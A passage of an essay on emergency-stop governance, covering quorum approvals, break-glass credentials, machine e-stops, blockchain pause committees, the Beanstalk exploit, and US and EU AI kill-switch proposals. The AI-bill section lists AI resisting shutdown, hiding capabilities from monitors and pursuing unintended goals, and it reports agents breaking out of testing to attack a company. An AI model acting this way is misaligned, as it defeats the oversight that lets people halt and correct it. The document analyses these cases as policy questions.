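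A company must also decide what happens when the approver doesn't answer. It can let certain people check out the password without approval and immediately alert everyone, which brings back the single-person override inside the PAM system. Supporters of a strict two-person rule would instead send the request to another approver within a few minutes.

If the vault is down, the company needs a credential stored outside it, such as a printed password in a sealed envelope. But the vault changes its passwords after use, so the printed one soon goes out of date. The company has to reprint the password after every change or keep one emergency account that the vault doesn't manage. Anyone who opens the envelope also bypasses the second approver, unless the company splits the credential between two envelopes.

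### Multi-party approval in a real emergency

AWS (2025) launched a quorum service, multi-party approval, in June 2025 to protect backups in logically air-gapped vaults, which AWS isolates from the customer's other systems. If an attacker takes over the customer's main account, the customer can request the backups from a clean recovery account. AWS opens access only once enough approvers agree, so nobody can use this emergency path alone.

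AWS requires an approval team to have at least three members and a threshold of at least two approvals, according to *Create an approval team*. It recommends setting the threshold below the size of the team, so that one absent member can't block everything. *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that any later change to the team needs the team's own approval, which stops an administrator from quietly replacing the members with friends. A request stays open for 24 hours, and AWS counts silence as a rejection.

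An administrator could still get round the quorum by impersonating its members. Approvers vote through Identity Center, AWS's central login service, whose administrators can reset their credentials, so one dishonest administrator could have voted as several approvers. In response, AWS (2026) began emailing approvers a six-digit code in February, which they must enter within ten minutes to complete a vote. This probably helps little if the same administrator runs the company's email, and it requires email to be working during the emergency.

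AWS's Multi-party approval service covers a short list of operations on backups and payment-encryption keys. *What is Multi-party approval?* states that the service may not be the best choice for operations that need "immediate execution without delay". AWS has a commercial reason to recommend its product widely, so this caveat weakens the case for a universal two-person rule. Restoring a large company's backups can take hours or days, so waiting for two votes adds little to the total time. The wait could matter much more if a faulty system is doing harm every minute.

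### When the outage disables the approvers too

The main objection to requiring a second person is that the failure that causes the emergency may also disable the approval system. AWS's multi-party approval depends on Identity Center, and AWS's emergency guidance plans for an outage of that service. An approval rule can also cause the emergency. Microsoft describes an organisation in which every Global Administrator must activate the role before using it, and activation requires approval. If the organisation never named approvers or has removed them all, and no other administrator who can approve is active, nobody can approve an activation and the organisation is locked out. Microsoft gives this as one reason to have emergency accounts that need no approval.

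Better staffing answers part of the objection. A company can put approvers on call in different time zones and quickly pass unanswered requests to someone else. It can also test whether approvers respond. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced a way to send test requests to a team, so administrators can find members who have left or stopped paying attention. AWS counts approvers as inactive if they don't respond in two or more sessions. But even available approvers can't vote if the login service is down.

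Companies can also keep the approval system separate from whatever is likely to fail. AWS has customers put the approval team for their backups in a separate recovery organisation and share it with their main one, so an attacker who controls the main organisation doesn't control the approvers' logins. Both organisations still use Identity Center, so a wide enough outage of that service could affect both.

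Other emergency routes also remove some dependencies and keep others. AWS describes an emergency login that works without Identity Center but still needs the customer's outside identity provider. For its service that runs software containers, AWS describes a route that uses a signed request and a list of permitted users already held by the control system, with no outside directory. If a company added an approval step to that route and the approver had to log in through an outside directory, the route would fail whenever the directory did.

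Split custody avoids this problem more completely, because two people can each bring half of a credential without any approval software. The AWS root arrangement works this way. It still needs AWS's sign-in page, but not the customer's identity provider or a voting portal.

The drawback is that particular people must be available. Suppose three administrators know the password, three others have MFA devices, and each has a 50% chance of answering in time. At least one person from each group will answer in 77% of emergencies. If any two of the same six could act, the figure would be 89%. An administrator whose device displays codes can read one over the phone, but a caller imitating a colleague's voice could obtain a code the same way. A physical security key resists that trick, but someone has to bring it in person.

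The outage objection is therefore a weaker argument against requiring a second person than it seems, but the arrangement Bistolfi and colleagues propose would have to change to work during a login failure. Their emergency account suits a company whose service has failed but whose login and approval systems still work. If the login system itself fails, the company needs an account that already has the necessary powers, with the credential split between people who can meet or talk. A small organisation may not have enough people to do this reliably at night.

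### Granting a request unless someone objects

Another possibility is to alert the second person and treat silence as consent. Cryptographers developed this idea for people who lose the key to their own data. *How to Recover a Cryptographic Secret From the Cloud* (Adei, Orsini and colleagues, 2023) describes a user, Alice, who stores an encrypted secret with a cloud company. The company must not be able to read the secret, but Alice must be able to recover it even after losing every device and forgetting every password.

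When Alice registers, she chooses a public identity and agrees an encryption key with a trusted execution environment, a part of the cloud company's processor that the company can't look into. If she later loses all her credentials, she creates a new key and posts a recovery request on a public ledger, an unforgeable record that anyone can read. Somebody else could post a request in her name, so a waiting period follows. If Alice still has her credentials and sees a request that isn't hers, she denies it. If nobody objects before the period ends, the ledger provides a "proof of silence". The trusted execution environment checks this proof, decrypts the secret and encrypts it again for the new key.

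A thief who steals Alice's phone might try to post a request before she does. If two valid requests compete, the system grants neither. This protects the secret but lets the thief block Alice, so the researchers suggest a fee that requesters get back only if they succeed. The design builds on Scafuro's 2019 "break-glass encryption", which let the owner detect that the cloud company had opened the data but not prevent it.

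Adei and colleagues acknowledge that silence is weak evidence of consent, because Alice may not have seen the request. The waiting period may therefore have to be very long, unless she pays somebody to watch the ledger for her. Someone recovering a cryptocurrency wallet can tolerate a long wait, but an engineer with a failing service can't wait several days.

A company could shorten the period by alerting more people. Suppose an engineer requests an emergency credential and the system notifies five other keyholders. It releases the credential as soon as one of them approves, or after ten minutes if nobody objects. An honest engineer waits ten minutes at most, provided nobody vetoes the request by mistake. A thief succeeds without anyone's approval only if all five miss the alert. If each has an 80% chance of responding in time, and those who respond recognise the fraud, all five miss it in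 0.03% of attempts. If the chance is 50%, they all miss it in 3.1%.

But if an outage cuts off all five keyholders at once, every request succeeds, including the thief's, and a capable attacker could cause the outage first. Under AWS's rule, silence means rejection, so such an outage would block the honest engineer as well as the thief. If one veto is enough to reject a request, a single dishonest or frightened keyholder can also block an override that everyone else supports. Requiring two vetoes would solve that, but would make a thief's request more likely to succeed.

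The waiting period is weaker than a strict two-person rule, because the system can release the credential without anyone else's consent. But it gives colleagues a chance to stop an override before it takes effect, whereas the hospital alerts go out only after the record is open. A ten-minute wait might still be too long in Povey's stormy-night scenario.

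## The case for letting one person stop a system but not restart it

A doctor who opens a locked record and an engineer who signs in as a Global Administrator both gain the power to read or change something, and their actions may be impossible to undo. The power only to halt a system is easier to grant. Some designers therefore set the number of approvers according to what an action can do. One person, or a very small group, may stop the system, but more people must agree before anyone restarts it, changes it or moves anything out of it.

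The earlier formula for single-person action gives a rough estimate of the benefit of letting one person only stop the system. Suppose again that five keyholders each have an 80% chance of answering, and that the operator requires one approval instead of three. If a misuse does as much harm as an unanswered emergency, the single-person rule is better only when more than about 94.5% of requests are honest. If the keyholder can only stop the system, and a wrongful stop does a tenth as much harm, that threshold falls to about 63%. The argument therefore depends on wrongful stops doing much less harm than unanswered emergencies, which is true of only some systems.

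### The emergency stop on a machine

Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, a single human action starts an emergency stop. The stop overrides every other function of the machine in every operating mode, as long as it doesn't interfere with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. The worker needs nobody's permission, and the machine must be designed so that the decision to stop it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects".

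The designer of an emergency stop, rather than the person who presses it, has to consider the consequences. ISO requires that the stop create no additional hazards, so some parts may have to keep running. A magnetic chuck, for instance, holds a piece of metal in place while a machine cuts it, and the piece could fly off if the chuck lost power along with the motor. A factory can let anyone press the button because a designer with time to think has already made pressing it safe. The operator of a computer service who hasn't done that work has a weaker reason to let anyone stop the service.

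Restarting the machine takes separate steps. The button locks in place when someone presses it, and no start command has any effect until someone releases it by hand, which ISO calls a reset. Someone must then start the machine with the normal control, because the reset doesn't start it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires this separation. An earlier edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) allowed a reset only at the place where someone had triggered the stop. For machines with a long pull-rope instead of a button, it required the instructions to tell staff to inspect the machinery along the whole rope before resetting it, so that they would find the reason for the stop.

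None of these rules requires a second person, so the worker who pressed the button may release it and restart the machine a few seconds later. The separation protects against an accidental restart while somebody's hand is still inside the machine, but does very little against a worker who means harm. Machinery is therefore a good precedent for letting one person stop a system, but not for making several people agree to restart it.

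Designers also choose how a machine stops. *Stop Categories*, from the robot maker Universal Robots, lists the three categories defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop because the machine's motion is no longer controlled as it comes to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. For an emergency stop, ISO allows category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment.

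Software has rough equivalents. An operator can cut the power to a server, let it finish the payment it is processing and then shut it down, or leave it running and refuse new requests. Refusing new requests is the gentlest but gives the least assurance that the system has stopped. The operator can also limit how much of the system a button stops. ISO normally expects an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but allows a smaller area if stopping all the linked machines could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

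Letting anyone stop a system doesn't ensure that someone will. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a death at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez also describes the risk that someone presses the button for no reason and the sudden halt injures riders. Dropping the second approver removes one cause of delay, but the person on duty may still hesitate, especially if the danger is harder to recognise than a man caught in an escalator.

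### Pause guardians and small committees

Some blockchain developers have written code that gives the power to stop a system and the power to restart it to different people. Their systems, called protocols, consist of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold large sums of money. A thief who finds a bug in a smart contract can empty it in seconds, but the token holders who govern many protocols take days to vote. Many protocols therefore have a pause guardian, an account that can switch off certain functions without a vote.

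The lending protocol Compound is a well-known example. Its guardian could halt new deposits and loans, but only a decision by the token holders could restart them. Users could still repay and withdraw in the meantime. A guardian's account may belong to one person with one key, or it may be a multisig, an account that acts only when a quorum of its owners sign. The code limits both kinds of guardian equally, but a thief needs to steal only one key to control a single-key account.

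Lido pools its users' ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and earns rewards on it. Its token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which makes decisions by vote, and a committee approves each batch of deposits before the ether goes to the operators who run Lido's servers. Under Lido's design for this committee, a deposit needs four of six signatures, but a single member can stop deposits. One member has this power because a quorum could collude with an operator to steal money, and one honest member could then prevent the theft.

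Lido is stricter about pausing withdrawals than deposits. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a contract that lets a committee pause withdrawals immediately, which takes three of the committee's six members, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*. On its blog, Lido explains that the quorum prevents any single party from controlling the tool. The stricter rule makes sense because a user who can't withdraw may need the money that week, while a user whose deposit is refused still has it.

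Lido considers it "utterly reckless" to let a committee pause and resume withdrawals freely, even with a quorum, so GateSeal has three limits. It works only once, it expires within a year even if unused, and its pause can last at most 14 days. The most damage a dishonest or hacked committee can do is therefore a 14-day pause, which the DAO can vote to end sooner. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, a proposal to extend the arrangement, argues that a mistaken pause does limited harm because it affects only withdrawals, and only temporarily. That is true for the protocol but less true for a user who needs the money to pay a debt, so the harm from needless stops has to be assessed separately.

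A small change in the code makes Lido's pauses end automatically. An ordinary pausable contract records only whether it is paused, so someone has to unpause it. Lido's contracts instead record the time at which the pause ends.

Lido based the length of the pause on how long its votes take. According to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, the first GateSeal could pause withdrawals for six days and expired on 1 May 2024. When Lido lengthened its votes from three days to five, *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* proposed a pause of 11 days, which is twice the voting time plus one day. This gives the DAO time to hold a second vote if the first one fails.

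Dual Governance, a 2025 change to the voting system, lets holders of Lido's staking token delay the DAO's decisions, so a decision can now take longer than any fixed pause. *LIP-28* describes a Reseal Committee that can make a GateSeal pause indefinite, only if the pause is already in force and holders are using their power to delay. The committee has the same six members as the GateSeal committee but needs five signatures instead of three, because an indefinite pause does more harm and is less urgent. Together, Lido's rules closely match the number of approvers to the effect of each action.

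| Action at Lido | Consent needed |
|---|---|
| Stop new deposits | One committee member |
| Make a deposit | Four of six committee members |
| Pause withdrawals for a fixed time | Three of six committee members |
| Make that pause indefinite | Five of the same six, under two conditions |
| End a pause early, or restore a used power to pause | A vote of the token holders |

MakerDAO, a lending protocol since renamed Sky, had a far more drastic stop and made it much harder to use. Its Emergency Shutdown closed the system for good and let people claim the assets that backed their coins. To trigger it, holders of the MKR token had to deposit a set total of tokens in a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module. The module destroyed the deposits, so nobody could raise a false alarm for free. One keyholder or a small committee could trigger the shutdown only if they owned enough MKR. This high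 threshold was appropriate because nobody could reverse the shutdown.

### One pause from trigger to expiry

Lido's token holders voted in May 2026, with nobody against, to replace GateSeal. One reason was that using a GateSeal on any contract used it up for all of them. Four Pillars, a research firm, gives the example of a committee that pauses two of eight contracts and then can't pause the other six. GateSeal also took a lot of work, because the DAO had to approve a new one every year.

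The replacement, described in Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, is permanent, and a committee that pauses one contract loses its power over that contract only. For example, if a researcher privately reports a bug in the contract that handles withdrawals, three of the six committee members can sign an instruction to pause it. CircuitBreaker checks that the committee is responsible for the contract, cancels the committee's power over it, pauses it for 21 days and confirms that the pause has taken effect. The committee can't end the pause or pause that contract again.

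The forum proposal *CircuitBreaker* explains why the pause lasts 21 days. It allows seven days to analyse the problem and prepare a vote, five days for the vote, another five for a second vote if too few people take part in the first, and at least four days before a decision takes effect. The repair can arrive on day 16 if the first vote passes, or on day 21, just as the pause ends, if the DAO needs a second. Token holders can vote to extend the pause, but if nobody acts, the contract starts working again on day 21 with the bug still in it.

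Lido's pause ends automatically, whereas ISO requires an emergency stop to last until a person resets it. ISO's rule suits a factory, where a machine that restarts by itself can crush somebody and leaving it off means losing some production. Lido's rule suits Lido because a pause without an end would let a few people lock up everybody's money. Halting an AI agent suspected of breaking into other companies' computers is closer to the factory case, because an automatic restart could resume the harm. But if a hospital depends on the halted system, a stop with no end date could do more harm than an automatic restart. AI law offers little guidance on the choice. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies when operation may resume.

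CircuitBreaker also addresses keyholders who have lost their keys or lost interest. Under the current settings, each committee must send a test transaction, which Lido calls a heartbeat, at least once a year. A committee that misses the deadline loses its powers, and only the DAO can restore them. The test shows that enough members can still sign, but not that the pause would work. Lido warns that CircuitBreaker doesn't check in advance whether it has permission to pause a given contract, and a later upgrade can remove that permission. The committee might discover the missing permission only when its instruction failed during an attack, much as Google's engineers discovered during a planned test that they couldn't reverse a change.

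There is little evidence on how these arrangements work under pressure. When the replacement was proposed, GateSeal had existed for three years and nobody had triggered it. It is mildly reassuring that no committee had abused it, but the members had not had to decide during an attack whether a warning was real.

### An emergency power that could move money

Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar, lost about $182 million on 17 April 2022, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. The thief used an emergency procedure that could do much more than stop the system. Beanstalk's users voted on proposals, and a successful proposal could run new code with access to the protocol's funds. Cyfrin, a blockchain security firm, reports that proposals ordinarily took effect after a delay meant to prevent hasty changes, but that an emergency function called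 emergencyCommit shortened the delay to one day if a proposal had 67% of the votes.

An attacker exploited Beanstalk's seemingly sensible rule of allowing faster action in return for more consent. The attacker bought enough of Beanstalk's coins to submit a proposal, wrote one that would hand over the protocol's assets, and waited a day. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk counted the votes at that instant, so votes that existed for only one transaction were enough. CertiK puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

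Beanstalk's founders could pause the protocol, and after the attack they did so and removed the voting system, according to town hall notes that Beanstalk published. By then the money was gone. The attack took a single transaction, so no person could have interrupted it, and the founders' only real chance to stop it was during the one-day wait, when the proposal was public. Cyfrin calls the proposal unusually empty, which might have made a careful reader suspicious but gave that reader little to object to. The pause was also hard to end. Days later the platform was still down because it had no money left, according to TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*, and a recovery plan from the development team, Beanstalk Farms (2022), listed attracting enough capital to restart among its goals.

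If Beanstalk's emergency procedure had only been able to pause the protocol, the attacker could have used the billion borrowed dollars only to pause it. The flaw was in how votes were counted, and counting only votes held before the loan would also have prevented the theft, but Beanstalk would have had to find the flaw first. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had audited, and that the developers disputed this. Limiting what an emergency procedure can do protects against flaws that nobody has noticed yet, regardless of who should have noticed them.

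### A power to stop that had run out

Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, had the opposite problem in November 2025, when attackers were draining its pools, the contracts that hold users' tokens for trading. Balancer had limited how long after launch a pool could be paused, and some older pools were reportedly past that limit, so nobody could pause them during the attack.

The limit made sense because users don't want a developer to keep power over their money forever, and new code is usually the most likely to contain serious bugs. But Balancer's case shows that a bug can stay hidden for longer than the power to stop it lasts. An expiry date on the power to pause can therefore leave users with no protection, unlike one on the pause itself, which protects them from a long stop. GateSeal carried the same risk in a milder form. In the discussion of *CircuitBreaker*, the proposed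 replacement for GateSeal, a supporter pointed out that Lido would be effectively unprotected between the expiry of one GateSeal and the approval of the next.

Lido's heartbeat is a better compromise. The committee keeps its power only as long as its members show that they can use it. A company could treat a stop-only credential the same way and cancel it if its holder misses a drill. It would need to alert somebody well before the cancellation, because a credential that lapses unnoticed leaves the company without the power to stop the system when it needs to, as Balancer was.

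### When short stops add up to a long one

A time limit on each stop achieves little if the same person can stop the system again as soon as it restarts. Someone who can order a four-hour halt as often as they like can keep the system off permanently by ordering six a day, even if the rules forbid a single permanent stop. Separating the power to stop from the power to restart is then worthless, because other people can restart the system but can't keep it running.

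One possible remedy is a cool-down period, a minimum time between the end of one stop and the start of the next. If a stop lasts p hours and the cool-down lasts c hours, the system can be off for at most p ÷ (p + c) of the time. With a four-hour stop and a 20-hour cool-down, that is about 17%. The cool-down has to apply to the whole system, not to each keyholder separately. If five keyholders each had their own cool-down, they could take turns and keep the system off for 20 hours in every 24.

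A cool-down also blocks a legitimate stop if a second emergency soon follows the first. A better rule would require more approvers for each successive stop. One keyholder could order the first stop in a week, two would have to agree to a second, and three to a third. An attacker with one stolen credential could then stop the system only once that week, while staff facing a second emergency could stop it again if a colleague agreed.

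A single-use rule is stricter. CircuitBreaker removes a committee's power to pause a contract as soon as the committee uses it, and only a vote of the token holders can restore it. Nobody has to prove that the committee acted in bad faith, which helps when the facts are unclear and the members are colleagues. Two of Lido's contracts affect withdrawals, one on the users' side and one on the operators' side, so a hostile committee could still cause 42 days of disruption by pausing one for 21 days and then the other. But the token holders can replace the committee in as little as nine days, with a five-day vote and the four-day wait, so the second pause would work only if they failed to do so during the first.

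If a keyholder can use the stop only once, an attacker who knows this can stage a false emergency, wait for the keyholder to stop the system, and attack once it is running again. Lido is partly protected because its pause lasts longer than the vote needed to restore the committee's power, provided token holders remember to hold that vote before the contract resumes. A company whose stop lasts four hours would need a second keyholder who had not yet used their stop.

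The other drawback is that people hesitate to use a power they can use only once. An engineer who will lose the power to stop a system by using it may wait for more evidence, and the delay could do more harm than a wrongful stop. The company can reduce this hesitation by restoring the power quickly after an honest mistake and by telling staff beforehand that it will. Removal should be automatic and temporary, and a reviewer should decide within a day or so whether to restore the power. If keyholders see the removal as a punishment, they will probably be less willing to act, like the riders who walked past the escalator button.

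Participants in the *CircuitBreaker* discussion also considered doing without keyholders. Anyone could pause a contract by proving that it had broken a rule it must always satisfy, for example that it never owes more than it holds. There would be no key to steal and no keyholder to threaten, and nobody could stop a contract without cause. But the proposal's author pointed out that outside events can make a protocol fail without breaking any of its written rules. Nobody could then stop it this way. Povey's objection to rules written in advance applies here too. For now, Lido relies on a committee.

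## Who could stop an AI system alone under current proposals

Lido's code sets how many signatures each kind of stop needs, but no American law does this for AI systems. Perez, writing in October 2026, finds that Congress has created no general power to halt an AI system, and that state AI laws make companies report, assess or disclose risks without giving anyone authority to stop a running system. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI but doesn't name anyone who may order a halt. The Commerce Department relied on an export-control directive when it acted against two Anthropic models that month.

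Several bills would fill this gap, but they differ on who should have the power. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of three AI proposals to advance. The House had one working week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. On 20 October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

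### An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office also posted a draft dated ten days earlier. The two versions seem to agree on the main points, though details may have changed. The House's record gives the introduced bill the same official title as the draft, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the same thresholds, triggers and officials for the introduced bill.

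The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

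The Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

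Only the last of these requires any harm, so the Secretary could act early. But something on the list must already have happened, so the power is narrower than its sponsors describe. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power over any system that can cause catastrophic harm, and presents the bill as an answer to two events: the attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. The draft probably covers neither. It excludes whatever happens during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents at the time, although a court might decide that the test ended when they broke out of it. The government objected to Anthropic's models because somebody had shown a way around their safeguards, which by itself isn't on the list.

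Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could go ahead over the objections of both. Reaching them takes time. If each of the three officials has an 80% chance of being available within ten minutes, all three will be available in 51% of emergencies, compared with 94% when any three of five keyholders are enough. Deputies and duty officers would raise the 51% figure, but the rule could still delay an order as a quorum requirement would, without giving anyone a veto. A veto might not add much, because all three officials answer to the President.

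How quickly the Secretary can act also depends on when the department learns of an incident. The draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the department relied on those reports, it could learn of an escaped system two weeks after the company did, and saving ten minutes on consultation would make little difference.

The Secretary could not stop an AI system alone. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers, so the company has to carry out the order itself. This gives some protection against a wrongful stop, because the company's staff might notice a forged order or one that named the wrong system. But they could also delay carrying out an order. The draft sets a fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, but only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine is about fifteen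 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. A company earning $50 billion a year from its models, however, takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost until the Attorney General obtained a court order. The draft also lets each company decide how many of its own people must agree before anyone carries out the Secretary's order.

If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration and must keep the system off in the meantime. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until noon on the following Monday to decide, and the petition is refused if the Secretary does not respond by then. The system could therefore be off for a week before the company learns that its petition has failed. AWS's approval service also treats a lack of response as a refusal, but there the effect is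 to keep a backup vault closed rather than to keep a service off while users wait. The company can also ask a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order if it files within 60 days.

The draft provides only weak review once the order has been given. The petition goes back to the Secretary who gave the order, whereas NHS Digital prevents staff from closing alerts they caused themselves. The required audit checks whether the company obeyed, not whether the order was justified. The Secretary must report the grounds to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline. The court is the only independent reviewer with power over the order, and only the company can petition it, so a hospital that depended on the system could not bring a challenge there itself.

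H.R. 9917 therefore follows the first of the three positions, in which one person acts at once and answers afterwards, but it requires less of a Cabinet secretary afterwards than many hospitals require of a doctor. It adopts only part of the case for stop-only authority. The company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that the model can be restarted. But an order has no end date, and the draft's only procedures for lifting one are the petition and the court. Unlike Lido's pause, which expires after 21 days, the Secretary's could continue indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

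The draft is also inconsistent about the harm a stop can do. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary has to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the emergency provision doesn't repeat that requirement. If the general rules lacked detail, nobody would have worked out the consequences of a stop in advance, which the designer of a machine's emergency stop has to do.

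### Leaving the switch with the developer

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and make developers responsible for deciding whether to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, refused and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay.

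Paul's objection blocked only the fast track, so the Senate can still consider the bill through its ordinary process. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

A developer can usually act faster than a government. Its engineers see the logs first and can often tell a fault from an attack. But the developer loses revenue and customers while its system is off, and an engineer who knows this may wait too long for more evidence. The government has less reason to delay, because it is less concerned with the company's revenue and has more reason to worry about being blamed for waiting too long.

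As Kennedy describes it, the bill follows none of the three positions. A company could let one engineer on the night shift shut the system down, or require five executives to approve the shutdown first, and it would have a kill switch in either case. The company would make the choice that matters most for speed and misuse, and customers and regulators might not know what it had chosen.

The two approaches can work together. H.R. 9917 would require a developer to maintain a switch and would not prohibit the developer from using it before the Secretary had heard of the problem. Either the developer or the Secretary could then initiate a stop, which makes a needed stop more likely but also means that a mistake by either could cause a wrongful one. If the developer had already halted the system, the Secretary would mainly have to decide whether it should stay off, and there would be time to consult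 colleagues.

### Acting before an incident

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The Secretary could therefore act while a system is still in training, before an incident of the kind that H.R. 9917 requires.

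A decision based on a prediction is harder to review afterwards. If a doctor opens a record because a patient is unconscious, a reviewer can check whether the patient was. If the Secretary suspends a training run and no catastrophe follows, a reviewer can't tell from the outcome whether the suspension prevented one or was needless, and can judge only the evidence the Secretary had at the time. The bill might improve that evidence, because a new under secretary could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices. Otherwise, the bill seems closest to letting one person act first.

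Senate negotiators have also discussed a role for federal courts if the government wants to block the release of a model it considers unsafe. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies could challenge the decision in court, but that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Whether the government could act alone would depend on when the court became involved. It could if the block took effect at once and the court reviewed it only after the company sued, but if the government had to persuade a judge first, the judge would be a second approver. Waiting for a judge is easier to justify for a model the public doesn't use yet than for one that is already doing harm.

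### Europe's stop button and its two-person check

The European Union has already adopted a stop requirement. Under Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or identify people at a distance.

Perez points out that requirements like this rarely specify who may stop the system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. The Act partly addresses this elsewhere by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify how many. A bank could probably comply either by letting one night-shift supervisor stop its system or by requiring three managers to agree. Article 14(4)(e) therefore requires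 a stop button but, like Kennedy's bill, leaves the choice between the three positions to someone else.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. The requirement does not cover stopping the system. If cameras at a stadium matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff would each have to check the match before anyone turned the visitor away. If the system began to flag every tenth person in the queue, one overseer could press the stop button.

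Together, the two paragraphs come close to the position that one person may stop a system while riskier actions need more people, but they lack a rule on who may switch the system back on.

The two-person check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A mistaken match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the second person may be missing where a mistake does the most harm. Unlike a break-glass procedure, this exception removes the second person from a whole category of decisions, urgent or not, and Article 14(5) doesn't require an alarm or a later review in place of the second person.

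### What has stopped AI systems so far

The forty instruments that Perez surveyed come from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. H.R. 9917 would do better than most on preservation because it would require the company to keep the weights and operating records, but it would do no better at specifying when a system may resume.

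Perez also examined what had stopped AI systems in practice. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently. He resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance. After he removed cases where AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (about 80%), and the other 241 ended in five ways.

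| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Private decisions account for more stops than any other single category, which gives some support to leaving the power to stop AI systems with developers. But developers also have more opportunities to act than anyone else, so the count doesn't show that they act when they should. Government bodies and courts together stopped more systems than private decisions did.

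Perez then asked what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means ready. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Overall, this supports proposals that give somebody the authority to order a stop. But for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over many steps with little supervision, the technology was mostly what was missing. H.R. 9917 and Kennedy's bill both impose a duty to build a working switch, and for agents that duty may therefore matter more than the choice of who may press it.

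The 340 unused stops are harder to interpret because people may have held back for reasons other than waiting for approval, as at the Somerville escalator.

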